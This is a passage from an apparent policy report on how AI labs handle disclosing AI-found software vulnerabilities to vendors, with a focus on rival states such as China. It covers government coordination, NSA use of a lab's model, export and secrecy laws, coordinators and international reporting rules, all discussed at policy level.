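Soldiers and spies also use "deconflict" to mean keeping one operation from exposing another. If labs told Gold Eagle what they planned to scan next, the NSA might learn that a lab was about to search a product the agency was exploiting. The NSA could then use the flaw heavily before it was fixed, or an official could suggest that the lab start with something else. There is no evidence that this has happened. Steering a lab away wouldn't protect a flaw for long if many other people were searching the same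 code. Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that "deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent", and that researchers elsewhere will scan whatever they want.

### Whether reports can reach offensive units

Neither the order nor the launch announcement mentions the VEP or bars Gold Eagle from passing reports to the NSA's hackers or Cyber Command. The NSA was consulted on the clearinghouse's design and the Pentagon supports it, so offensive staff could apparently see a report without anyone breaking a published rule.

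The VEP's charter partly fills this gap, since some agency should presumably submit any flaw that a lab reports to Gold Eagle before telling the vendor. But the charter doesn't specify which agency should do this when several share a database.

A stronger safeguard may come from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. The senior official told The Record that this law makes Gold Eagle possible. The law lets federal agencies use what companies share only for listed purposes, mainly protecting computer systems, identifying threats and flaws, and dealing with certain serious crimes and dangers. Using a shared zero-day to break into a Chinese ministry doesn't fit those purposes well.

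An agency's lawyers could still argue that spying on foreign hackers helps to identify threats to American systems. The law also restricts how agencies use the information more than who sees it, since the Defense Department may receive it. The protection lasts only as long as the law, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* suggests that contract terms could replace the protections if they lapsed or didn't fully cover Gold Eagle. A lab could also use contract terms to ban offensive use outright.

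Most public criticism of Gold Eagle has been about competence, with little about offensive use. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center lacks the analysts for a programme of this size, and that the Treasury lacks the Center's relationships with researchers and vendors. She also called a central store of unpatched flaws "a juicy target for adversaries". Officials told The Record they were building a way to distribute flaws without risking leaks. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding firm Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in, but Moussouris said a clearinghouse that checked reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected would be valuable.

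The shortage of analysts could delay disclosures without any agency intending it. According to Cybersecurity Dive, reports could sit for weeks or months before anyone reviewed them. If Anthropic relied on Gold Eagle to tell a maintainer about a serious flaw, its planned 30-day deadline could pass before the maintainer heard anything. Outsiders would struggle to tell such a delay from a deliberate one. A lab can avoid the problem by reporting directly to the vendor at the same time.

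GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* concludes that the clearinghouse will succeed only if industry trusts it enough to share findings. A published rule on offensive use would probably help build that trust, particularly among labs that want foreign maintainers to trust them.

### The NSA's use of Mythos

The NSA doesn't need a lab's findings if it can run the lab's model. On 19 April, less than two weeks after Project Glasswing began, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the agency had access to Mythos Preview. One source said it was among the organisations that Anthropic had not named. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA didn't respond. British intelligence, by contrast, said it had access through the country's AI Security Institute.

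Bloomberg then reported that the NSA was testing Mythos on Microsoft's software. According to the summary of that report in *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026), the model's speed and efficiency impressed the agency, but officials didn't say which bugs it had found or whether the NSA already knew of them. The tests could have been entirely defensive, because the NSA protects government networks that run Windows.

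In early June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the newspaper spoke to two people familiar with the arrangement. The newspaper's sources expected the model to be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. The sources didn't know whether the engineers were assisting live operations or only adapting the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*.

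The NSA very probably had access to Mythos, since several outlets reported it from their own sources and nobody denied it. The claim about offensive work is plausible but rests on those two anonymous sources. No published account identifies a flaw the NSA found with the model, let alone one that it kept secret.

CISA, the government's cyber defense agency, apparently got Mythos later than the NSA. *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 11 June that officials were still considering whether CISA should use the model to scan federal networks. The NSA had reportedly had it for nearly two months by then.

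Sharing a model with an intelligence agency creates a conflict over the lab's own disclosures. Anthropic's records suggest that its models often find the same bug more than once, so the NSA and Anthropic would probably find many of the same flaws if both used those models to search the same code. Each report Anthropic sends could then deprive the NSA of a zero-day. The overlap should be largest in open-source projects, because Anthropic says it studies private code only with authorisation and the NSA has no such rule. Flaws in Tenda's or Hikvision's own firmware are therefore less likely to cause a conflict with Anthropic than with OpenAI, whose policy covers private code.

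Engineers who work inside the agency could also learn which flaws it holds. They would normally have security clearances, which forbid them to tell colleagues about classified work. Anthropic's disclosure staff could still report the same flaw if they found it independently. But an engineer who moved between the two jobs would have to avoid using what they learned at the agency to speed up or delay reports. The published accounts don't describe how Anthropic keeps the two kinds of work apart.

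### Consulting the government on timing

In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave the clearest public example so far of labs letting officials influence a disclosure. Researchers at each company, testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the two labs told the government promptly and will not publish their methods.

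Three days earlier, the NSA had urged the operators of classified and military networks to move immediately to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers and relies on different mathematics. The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office also announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). None of the three named the affected algorithms.

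Some organizations got more detail than others. The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Cloudflare's chief executive said his company had also been briefed. There is no sign that Chinese or Russian companies received anything beyond the public warnings, although many of them use the same encryption.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that, as he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. This could silence the outside experts best placed to judge whether the secrecy is justified. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and was exploiting them, a question nobody without access to classified information can answer. He thinks the VEP probably doesn't cover attacks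 on the mathematics of encryption. If he is right, the NSA could have kept such a discovery to itself without asking the other agencies.

The labs described a consultation, and none of this shows that officials demanded a delay. The labs also had a good reason of their own to keep the methods secret. No vendor can patch the mathematics behind an encryption standard, and replacing the standard across the internet takes years, so publishing the details would help attackers everywhere. The case for secrecy is much weaker for a flaw in a Tenda router, because one company can fix it, perhaps within weeks.

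A lab can consult officials and still publish its findings. Anthropic showed separate research on post-quantum encryption to the government and outside cryptographers, then published it on 30 November. A delay can last only until someone else makes the same discovery. Two labs had already found the weaknesses independently, and they acknowledged in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs".

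### Contracts and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

An agency that pays a lab can restrict disclosure through the contract. A standard Defense Department clause forbids contractors from releasing even unclassified information about their contract work without approval, unless it comes from fundamental research or is already public. If OpenAI searched Hikvision's firmware under such a contract, it would need the department's permission to tell Hikvision what it found. The clause wouldn't cover a flaw OpenAI found in its own separate research.

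The government can also penalise a lab for refusing its terms. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. When talks failed in early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which bars defence contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) notes that the government more typically gives this label to companies it suspects of ties to adversary governments.

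The Pentagon relied on two legal provisions, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results:

| Court | Date | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court in San Francisco | August 2026 | The designation was unlawful retaliation |
| Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | 25 September 2026 | The parallel designation was lawful, by two votes to one |

*Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports the first ruling. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports the second, in which the majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work. The second ruling let the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

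This dispute had nothing to do with vulnerability reports. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, and if it asked a lab to hold back a Hikvision report for two months, the lab would know the consequences Anthropic faced for refusing the Pentagon. The NSA could therefore put pressure on the lab without making a threat.

The case also shows that such pressure has limits. Anthropic kept to its position, and the NSA reportedly went on using Mythos despite the designation, which suggests that the agency needed the lab too. The San Francisco ruling would help a lab argue that the government may not punish it for speaking to a vendor. Officials might cite the appeals court's reasoning to call a lab that exposes their zero-days an unreliable supplier. That argument would be weak, since reporting a flaw in a Chinese camera doesn't make the lab's own model less reliable.

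Intelligence officials won't always want a delay. Healey and Daniel recall that the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the vendors.

### Whether the government could order a lab to stay silent

Of the government's legal powers, export control is probably the quickest way to block a private report. Commerce showed with its June letter to Anthropic that it will use this power against a lab at short notice. The other powers people often mention fit a bug report less well.

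**Patent secrecy orders.** Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can forbid inventors to disclose an invention if a defence agency considers disclosure harmful to national security. Each order lasts a year, but the government can renew it, and breaking one can bring up to two years in prison. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, received an order for an encryption device. The government lifted the order within weeks after protests. But the act applies to inventions in patent applications, and a lab that reports a router flaw has no reason to file one, so it can easily stay outside the act.

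**Classification.** Officials can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it or controls it, so they can't classify a lab's own discovery. They can classify a flaw the lab found under a classified contract, and their reasons for wanting a delay can also be classified. Suppose an NSA officer tells OpenAI's security chief, who has a clearance, that the agency is using the Hikvision flaw. OpenAI's discovery remains unclassified, but the NSA's interest in it is classified. The security chief can't tell colleagues why the report is late, and may worry that speeding it up would look like sabotaging an operation.

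The **Defense Production Act**, a 1950 law, lets the president collect information about industry and make companies fill government orders before other customers'. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers of powerful models to share safety test results, and President Trump revoked that order in 2025. During the dispute over Claude, Pentagon officials threatened to use the act to get the model on their own terms. An agency could try to use it to demand a lab's list of unreported flaws. The agency could also place a priority order so large that the lab's security staff had little time left for disclosures. Neither use would forbid the lab to report a flaw to Hikvision, and the act would be very hard to read as allowing such a ban.

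Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies compel American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The NSA may not use it to target OpenAI, an American company, but could target a Hikvision engineer who uses an American email service and read OpenAI's report when it arrived. Outside the United States, the agency can intercept messages without going through an American company. These powers help it learn of a report but don't let it block one. Encrypting the report would make interception harder.

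**Court orders.** The government could ask a judge to stop a disclosure. In 2008 the Massachusetts transit authority persuaded a federal judge to bar three MIT students from presenting flaws in Boston's fare cards at a hacking conference. Another judge lifted the order ten days later, after the conference had ended and its attendees had received the slides. American courts are very reluctant to forbid publication in advance, even on national security grounds. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judges might be more willing to block a private report to a company that must pass it to the Chinese government than to block a newspaper article or a conference talk.

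A prosecutor might also cite the Espionage Act, which makes it a crime to give a foreign government information about national defence with reason to believe it will harm the United States. Courts have generally applied it only to information the government was trying to keep secret. A flaw that OpenAI found itself wouldn't normally qualify, but the prosecutor's case would be stronger if officials had told the company that an agency was using the same flaw.

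There seems to be no public case of the government using any of these laws to stop an AI lab from reporting a flaw to a foreign vendor. Some of the powers come with gag orders, so the lack of public cases is only modest evidence that it hasn't tried. Predicting how a court would rule is largely guesswork. A lab might never find out, because it would lose less by agreeing to a few weeks' delay than by suing an agency that is also a customer.

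### How a lab could make interference visible

A lab can best limit officials' ability to interfere by telling the vendor before it tells the government, or within the same hour, because a request for delay would then arrive too late. The drawback with vendors in China is that the industry ministry may know of the flaw within two days.

If the lab does tell the government first, it could at least publish the dates. A ledger of hashes like Anthropic's, extended to every confirmed finding, would make it much harder to drop one quietly. A record for one hypothetical flaw in a Tenda router might look like this:

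| Date | What the lab does | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Confirms the flaw | A hash and the date |
| 3 March | Tells CISA | "Government told" and the date |
| 10 March | Receives a request for delay | One more request in a yearly total |
| 9 April | Tells Tenda | "Vendor told" and the date |
| After the patch | Publishes the details | The product's name, which anyone can check against the hash |

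Once the details were public, readers could see that Tenda had waited 39 days for the report and that the government had known for 37 of them. One slow report might only mean that staff were busy. If Chinese vendors regularly waited 39 days and other vendors ten, the lab would have to explain why. That comparison would need a fair number of Chinese cases, and no lab is publicly known to have any yet.

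The lab could also accept requests only in writing from a named official, let each one lapse after, say, 14 days, and refuse to hear classified reasons. Refusing classified reasons would keep its disclosure staff free to talk about their decisions, though they would sometimes have to turn down a request without knowing how good the reasons were. Staff who work inside an agency should have no role in choosing which reports go out.

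Secret orders are harder to reveal. Companies may publish the number of national security orders they receive for customers' data, but only in broad ranges. Some also publish a "warrant canary", a regular statement that they have received no secret order, and stop publishing it if they receive one. Courts haven't settled whether the government can force a company to keep publishing the statement after it becomes false.

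Even a complete ledger would omit searches that never took place. If an official, citing deconfliction, persuaded a lab not to scan Hikvision's firmware, there would be no finding to record. A lab could partly address this by publishing, some months later, a list of the products it had scanned and any it had agreed to skip. It still could not reveal what the NSA finds on its own with the same model.

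## Coordinators, early-notice programmes and international rules

A lab that doesn't want to deal directly with a Chinese or Russian vendor can give its report to a coordinator, an organisation that passes vulnerability reports from finders to vendors. A coordinator can keep the lab's name out of the report, and it may get an answer from a company that ignores emails from people it doesn't know. Under China's reporting rule, a Chinese vendor must still inform the industry ministry within two days, whoever the report came from.

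### How a coordinator handles a report

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated disclosures for decades and runs VINCE, the platform that Gold Eagle also uses. Suppose OpenAI reports a flaw in a Tenda router to CERT/CC. According to the center's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, analysts try to verify the report and decide whether to take the case. They may refuse if the flaw is minor or they are short of time. If they accept, they contact Tenda and plan to publish a public note 45 days after their first attempt to reach the company, or on another date agreed with the finder.

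The 45-day deadline applies whether or not Tenda has a patch. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows earlier publication if attackers are already using the flaw, and later publication if the fix requires changing a technical standard. Anthropic's planned 30-day deadline for serious flaws would expire first, so Anthropic and CERT/CC would have to agree on a date.

CERT/CC gives the vendor the finder's name unless the finder objects. Everyone in a VINCE case can read its discussion and see a list of the other participants, according to CERT/CC's *General Policy Questions*. To stay anonymous, OpenAI would have to ask CERT/CC not to name it, keep out of the discussion and let CERT/CC relay any technical questions. Relaying questions could delay the fix if Tenda's engineers had trouble reproducing the bug.

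The lab's own government may also hear about the flaw this way. CERT/CC is part of a research institute that the Defense Department sponsors, and its Senate testimony, *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (Manion, 2018), says it works closely with the Department of Homeland Security. CERT/CC's policy states no duty to tell an agency about every flaw, but before publication it generally shares details with trusted parties who can help with the solution, and it lists its sponsors among them. A lab that chose CERT/CC to keep its distance from both governments could therefore end up informing Washington as well as Beijing.

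### Japan's route

Japan divides the work between IPA, a government-backed technology agency, and JPCERT/CC, the country's main incident response team. Under IPA's *Information Security Early Warning Partnership*, a finder reports a flaw to IPA, which passes it to JPCERT/CC to contact the developer. Like CERT/CC, JPCERT/CC aims to publish 45 days after first trying to contact the developer, but its deadline is softer. The finder agrees to keep the flaw secret until publication and can ask to be released from that promise only after a year.

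The system covers software widely used in Japan. A flaw in a Xiaomi phone might qualify, but one in the code that Kylin's developers wrote almost certainly wouldn't. JPCERT/CC at first dealt mainly with finders in Japan. As more reports came from abroad, it published a policy on which ones it would coordinate, as Uchiyama (2018) explained in *JPCERT/CC Publishes "Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure Policy"*.

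Because reports go to IPA first, a state-backed body has the details from the first day. The guideline makes recommendations and doesn't require anyone to pass unpatched flaws to ministries or intelligence agencies. Under the guideline, everyone involved should keep the information from unrelated third parties. This still depends on trust, because an outsider can't check whether an agency has asked to see a particular report.

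CERT/CC sometimes shares reports with its counterparts in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands to contact more vendors, so a Californian lab's finding could reach a Chinese company through the Japanese coordinator. The lab would still be subject to American export law, which also covers controlled American information re-exported from another country. CERT/CC's obvious counterpart in China is CNCERT, the national response team, but a report sent there would reach the Chinese state before the vendor.

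### Flaws that affect many vendors

Coordination is much harder when one flaw affects dozens of companies. For example, many router makers build dnsmasq into their products, and the first to publish a fix exposes the others' customers to attack. Manion called disclosure between one finder and one vendor "largely a solved problem" but said disclosure to many vendors was still unsolved.

In 2020, FIRST, a global association of security response teams, published *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure*, which sorts vendors by their place in the supply chain. An upstream vendor makes the shared component, downstream vendors build it into their products, and peer vendors make separate versions of the same technology. All of them should agree on a timetable, with one coordinator in the lead, and a group that shares information about flaws can expel a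 member that leaks it. If too many companies are involved to keep a flaw secret, the finder or vendor can announce only that it exists and when the fix will arrive. OpenSSL's developers did this in April 2016, five days before releasing their patches.

FIRST also gives httpoxy as an example of what happens when nobody tells peer vendors about a flaw. Someone found the flaw in one piece of web software in 2001, and others rediscovered it many times over the next 15 years. Nobody investigated whether similar products had it until an exploit turned up in the wild in 2016. That investigation produced 14 CVE identifiers.

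Coordinators sometimes leave a vendor out deliberately. Manion said this can be necessary when a vendor's disclosure policy conflicts with the embargo or the vendor "otherwise cannot be trusted to cooperate". These criteria concern conduct rather than nationality, but a Chinese company could fail them through no fault of its own, because Chinese law requires it to share the flaw with a ministry that is not party to the embargo.

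Manion described a milder option of notifying vendors that won't accept long embargoes shortly before publication. This could work quite well with Tenda for a dnsmasq flaw, because the dnsmasq developers would already have written the patch and Tenda would only need to add it to its firmware. The Chinese ministry's head start would also shrink from weeks to days. Short notice would work badly for a flaw in Tenda's own code, since only Tenda can write that patch and would have almost no time to do so.

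### FIRST's suspension of Huawei

In September 2019 FIRST suspended Huawei's membership, citing changes to American export rules. The company had been on the Entity List since May. FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei* reports that Huawei lost access to the discussion groups where members share threat details, and to an automated system for sharing malware information. FIRST said it regretted the decision and hoped to resolve the problem with Huawei and the Commerce Department.

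At the time, a temporary licence already let Americans tell Huawei about flaws in its products. But that exemption was narrow, and FIRST's members share much more than reports about each other's products. FIRST's lawyers evidently didn't think it was enough. Much the same could happen to any forum that must show that every exchange with a listed company is exempt.

The suspension was supposed to be temporary, but a directory kept by TF-CSIRT, a European association of response teams, still listed Huawei as a non-member of FIRST in November 2025. The entry gives an address for reporting flaws to Huawei's security team and shows that the team joined an African and Islamic network of response teams in 2021. A lab could therefore still reach Huawei directly, but Huawei had lost its regular place in the group where many vendors plan their response together.

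FIRST also suspended a Russian member in March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine. *Kaspersky's statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (Kaspersky ICS CERT, 2022) said this harmed the whole industry by undermining trust between experts in different countries. The argument is self-interested, but suspensions do make it harder to reach Russian vendors, and outsiders already know very little about them.

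### Spectre and Meltdown

The clearest case of early notice across the US–China divide involved Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that affected nearly every computer processor made in recent decades and that no single company could fix. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions are coming next and starts on them early. The flaws let a malicious program use the traces of this early work to read other programs' memory, including passwords and encryption keys. Cloud computing companies were particularly exposed because their customers share machines.

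| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Google's Project Zero tells the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm. Arm tells some customers within ten days |
| June 2017 to January 2018 | The companies prepare fixes in secret. Lenovo, Alibaba and Huawei are among those told |
| 3 January 2018 | The news comes out six days ahead of schedule. The Department of Homeland Security and CERT/CC learn of the flaws from public reports |
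| 24 January | A House committee asks seven technology companies to explain the secrecy |
| 28 January | *The Wall Street Journal* reports that Intel told Chinese companies before the US government |
| 31 January | Intel replies to the House committee |
| 15 February | The Senate Commerce Committee sends its own questions |
| 11 July | The Senate committee holds a hearing |

The White House's top cybersecurity official said the NSA hadn't known either, according to Fox Business' copy of the *Journal*'s report, *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*. The Senate Commerce Committee (2018) wrote that telling Chinese customers first had raised the question of whether a foreign government could have exploited the flaws. It asked companies to name every outside body they had told before publication, including foreign governments.

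Intel (2018) had already told the House committee in its letter of 31 January that, before the news broke, it had informed only companies that could help develop, test or install the fixes. Intel sells components, so it relies on computer makers and cloud providers to get updates to users. It had seen no sign of attacks, and thought that telling more people would increase the risk of a leak without producing fixes any faster. It had planned to brief governments before the agreed publication date of 9 January, but the news came out first.

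This explains why Lenovo and Alibaba learned of the flaws before the US government did. Lenovo builds computers and Alibaba runs China's largest cloud service, and a government agency couldn't have patched either. But because the agencies were left out, the government's first public advice linked to a notice saying that only a new processor would fully remove the flaws, and officials later had to tell people to install patches instead. Smaller American cloud companies also had to catch up with rivals that had worked on the problem for six months.

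Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, called it a "near certainty" that the Chinese government learned of the flaws early, because the authorities there routinely monitor such communications. Alibaba called the idea that it had shared the information "speculative and baseless", and Lenovo pointed to its non-disclosure agreement with Intel. Such an agreement does not stop the state from reading Lenovo's email. Researchers found no evidence of misuse, but this is weak reassurance because an attack through these flaws might leave no trace in ordinary computer logs.

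Notes from a 2015 meeting convened by the NTIA (2015), a Commerce Department agency, call this worry a "silent leak", in which the participants believe the embargo is holding when it isn't. The notes rank this as worse than a public leak, which at least lets defenders know they need to hurry.

At the July hearing, senators were angrier that the US government was told late than that anyone else was. Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018) reports that Bill Nelson called the late notice inexcusable and that Maggie Hassan wanted ways to require the government's suppliers to notify Homeland Security promptly. On keeping such information from China, Manion says in Defense One's *China Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs Before the US* (2018) that "the internet doesn't stop at national borders" and that a finder can hardly control what foreign companies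 tell their governments.

Manion thought the companies could have told the US government sooner, but saw a problem in deciding which other governments to tell. One option is to tell only those that will keep the embargo and use the information for defence. Microsoft already had a programme that gave qualified governments five days' notice. That notice would have come a day too late, because the news of Spectre and Meltdown broke six days before the planned disclosure.

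The Chinese government would probably learn of a similar flaw sooner today. China's two-day reporting rule, which came in after Spectre and Meltdown, may also apply to Intel, which sells processors there. Intel might then have to report such a flaw to China's industry ministry but would still be free not to tell the US government.

### Microsoft and the SharePoint attacks

Microsoft gives security companies advance details of flaws in its products through the Microsoft Active Protections Program, which began in 2008. Members use the details to prepare antivirus and firewall updates that can block attacks as soon as the patch comes out. They receive the details between about a day and two weeks before the patch, depending on how thoroughly Microsoft has vetted them. By 2025, about a dozen members were Chinese.

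In May 2025 a researcher from the Vietnamese company Viettel demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, at a hacking contest in Berlin. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest, said that Microsoft notified programme members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft released a patch on 8 July but later dated the first attempted attacks to 7 July. The patch was incomplete, and around 18 July attackers began using variants of the attack that got past it. They broke into hundreds of servers, and the US nuclear weapons agency was among the victims. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China and linked two of them to the Chinese state.

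Childs thought the most likely explanation was that a member of the programme leaked the flaw, and the timing fits, but nobody has publicly established this. Microsoft expelled a Chinese firm, Hangzhou DPTech, from the programme in 2012 for leaking details of a Windows flaw. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft also suspected two Chinese members of a leak after attacks on its email software in 2021.

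However, the attackers could have learned of the flaw in other ways. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable suggested that they could have found it themselves, and noted that a researcher had used Google's Gemini model to help reproduce the attack. ProPublica reported that engineers in China helped to maintain SharePoint for Microsoft. A leak isn't needed to explain the larger wave of attacks after 18 July, since by then anyone could study the faulty patch. Only the attempts on 7 July are hard to explain without early knowledge of the flaw, and even then the attackers could have discovered it independently.

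Microsoft tightened the programme anyway. In August 2025 it told Bloomberg that members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, including China, would no longer receive proof-of-concept code. Instead, they would get a more general written description at the same time as the patch. Microsoft didn't disclose what its investigation had found.

The new rule depends on a country's law and not on any one company's conduct, so no one has to prove who leaked. The drawback is that Chinese users' security software will start blocking new attacks later. AI labs could copy part of the idea by sending a Chinese vendor a description without a working exploit. They couldn't copy the delay, because a security firm can wait for Microsoft's patch, but Tenda has to know about a flaw in its own router before it can write a patch.

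### Europe's 24-hour rule

The EU also requires manufacturers to report some flaws to governments. This duty took effect on 11 September 2026 under the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products that contain software. It applies to any manufacturer that sells in the EU, so Hikvision and Xiaomi have reporting duties in both Europe and China.

| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | China's 2021 rules |
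|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reliable evidence that attackers have exploited a flaw in the vendor's product | Any flaw the vendor learns of in its product |
| Deadline | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for more detail, 14 days after a fix for the final report | Two days |
| Recipient | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The industry ministry, which informs the police ministry's centre and CNCERT |
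| Detail required before a patch | The general nature of the flaw and the attack | Technical characteristics, potential harm and range of impact |
| Who may hear next | Response teams in other EU countries where the vendor sells the product | Members of CNCERT's database, including an office of the Ministry of State Security |
| Safeguards | The first team can delay sharing on security grounds, but the law has no express ban on offensive use | A general clause limits use to "safeguarding cybersecurity" |
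| Maximum fine | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Usually 500,000 yuan, or 10 million in the worst cases |

The trigger matters most for AI-discovered flaws. When a lab reports a new flaw to a German company, attackers normally haven't used it yet, so the company has nothing to report under this rule. The lab's own testing doesn't count as exploitation, because the law concerns malicious attackers. If the lab sent the same report to Hikvision, the Chinese ministry would learn of the flaw within two days, while European authorities would learn of it only if attacks began.

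More than 50 security experts objected to the European duty in an open letter in October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the law. They included the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, Katie Moussouris, and Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. They warned that dozens of government agencies would gain access to a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse and hackers could steal. They also feared that vendors would become warier of researchers if every report might create paperwork.

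The experts wanted the EU to bar agencies from using the reports for intelligence or attack, and to start the reporting period only once a fix existed. Lawmakers did neither, though they made clear that vendors needn't report flaws found through good-faith research. The objection about spying is weaker than it would be against the Chinese rule, because European vendors must report only flaws that at least one attacker already has, but it still has some force. A flaw that one criminal gang is using may be new to 27 governments, and a skilled searcher can learn where to look from even a general description. The duty is less than three months old, so there is little evidence yet of how well the safeguards work.

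From December 2027 the same law will also require some companies to notify vendors in rival states. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its product will have to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, and share any fix it has written. The duty has no general exception for Chinese suppliers, so a German company that finds a flaw in the Chinese communications module inside its solar equipment will have to tell the module's supplier. An American company selling similar equipment in Europe could face a conflict if its supplier were on the Entity List, because sending the supplier a patch might need a US licence.

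### The UN norm and US–China talks

Nearly every government has accepted the principle that states should "encourage responsible reporting" of vulnerabilities and share information on available remedies. It is one of 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave online, which a group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on in 2015. The UN General Assembly endorsed the norms that year. In 2021 a second expert group suggested that states consider legal protection for researchers and clear policies for handling the flaws they learn of.

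A working group open to all UN members finished in July 2025 with a consensus report that kept the norms in place. The group also agreed to set up a permanent UN forum on the subject, due to begin in 2026. The norm on vulnerabilities therefore survived a period of very poor relations between the major powers, but it is still voluntary. Russia has long wanted a binding treaty, which the United States and its allies have resisted.

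The norm is too vague to settle what an AI lab should do. It doesn't define "responsible", set a deadline or specify whether the vendor should learn of a flaw before the government does. China can present its two-day rule as responsible reporting, and the United States can do the same with a review process that sometimes keeps flaws secret. A lab that reports a flaw to Tenda can fairly claim to follow the spirit of the norm. But the norm is addressed to states, and it doesn't protect the lab if Commerce objects or a Chinese agency exploits the flaw.

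The working group also created a directory of government contacts, which opened in May 2024. One state can use it to reach the right officials in another during a serious cyber incident. In principle, American officials could use it to warn Chinese officials about a dangerous flaw in software used in both countries, but labs have no access to it.

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November their presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two countries seem to have no comparable public agreement on AI-discovered flaws, even for shared code such as the Linux kernel, where each has an interest in the other patching quickly.

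## Whether labs should notify vendors in rival states

No law, treaty or published lab policy settles whether OpenAI should tell Tenda about a flaw in a Tenda router. A lab could notify every vendor on the same terms, notify vendors only under certain conditions, decide based on who uses the product, or withhold flaws in a rival government's own systems. Hardly anyone has publicly defended any of these as a rule for AI labs, so most of the arguments have to come from older debates about governments and human researchers.

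Labs are already making this decision. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, observes that a private company now decides whether, when and to whom to disclose a flaw, and that Anthropic is in practice "behaving like a regulator".

### Notify every vendor on the same terms

Under this rule, Tenda would get the same report as Cisco, with the same deadline. Anthropic's written policy comes close to this rule because it makes no distinction by country, but the company hasn't argued for equal treatment as a principle.

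A supporter would argue that notification protects people who have no say in China's foreign policy, such as the staff and patients of a clinic in Chengdu that runs Kylin. Many of the people at risk from flaws in Chinese products don't live in China. Selective disclosure would also damage trust in the lab, because a vendor that knows the lab withholds some flaws has to wonder what it is keeping back. Apple, Microsoft and Google get many of their bug reports from Chinese researchers, who might start choosing which vendors to notify by nationality too.

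A uniform rule is also easy to defend under pressure. If an intelligence officer asks for a two-month delay, the lab can say that it makes no exceptions.

One objection is that the same disclosure terms carry different risks for different vendors. Cisco can keep a report private while its engineers write a patch, but Tenda must inform the Chinese industry ministry within two days, and an intelligence office may read the report soon after. If it does, the lab will have helped Chinese spies break into routers in other countries.

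A supporter could reply that those spies may find the flaw without the lab's help. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, yet it identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. If students can do this, the Ministry of State Security (MSS) presumably can. Chinese models are also improving quickly. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2 could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working as an agent, and Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that restricting access to Mythos "only buys time". On this view, a report tells the ministry about a flaw it might soon have found anyway, and users get a patch that only the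 vendor can write.

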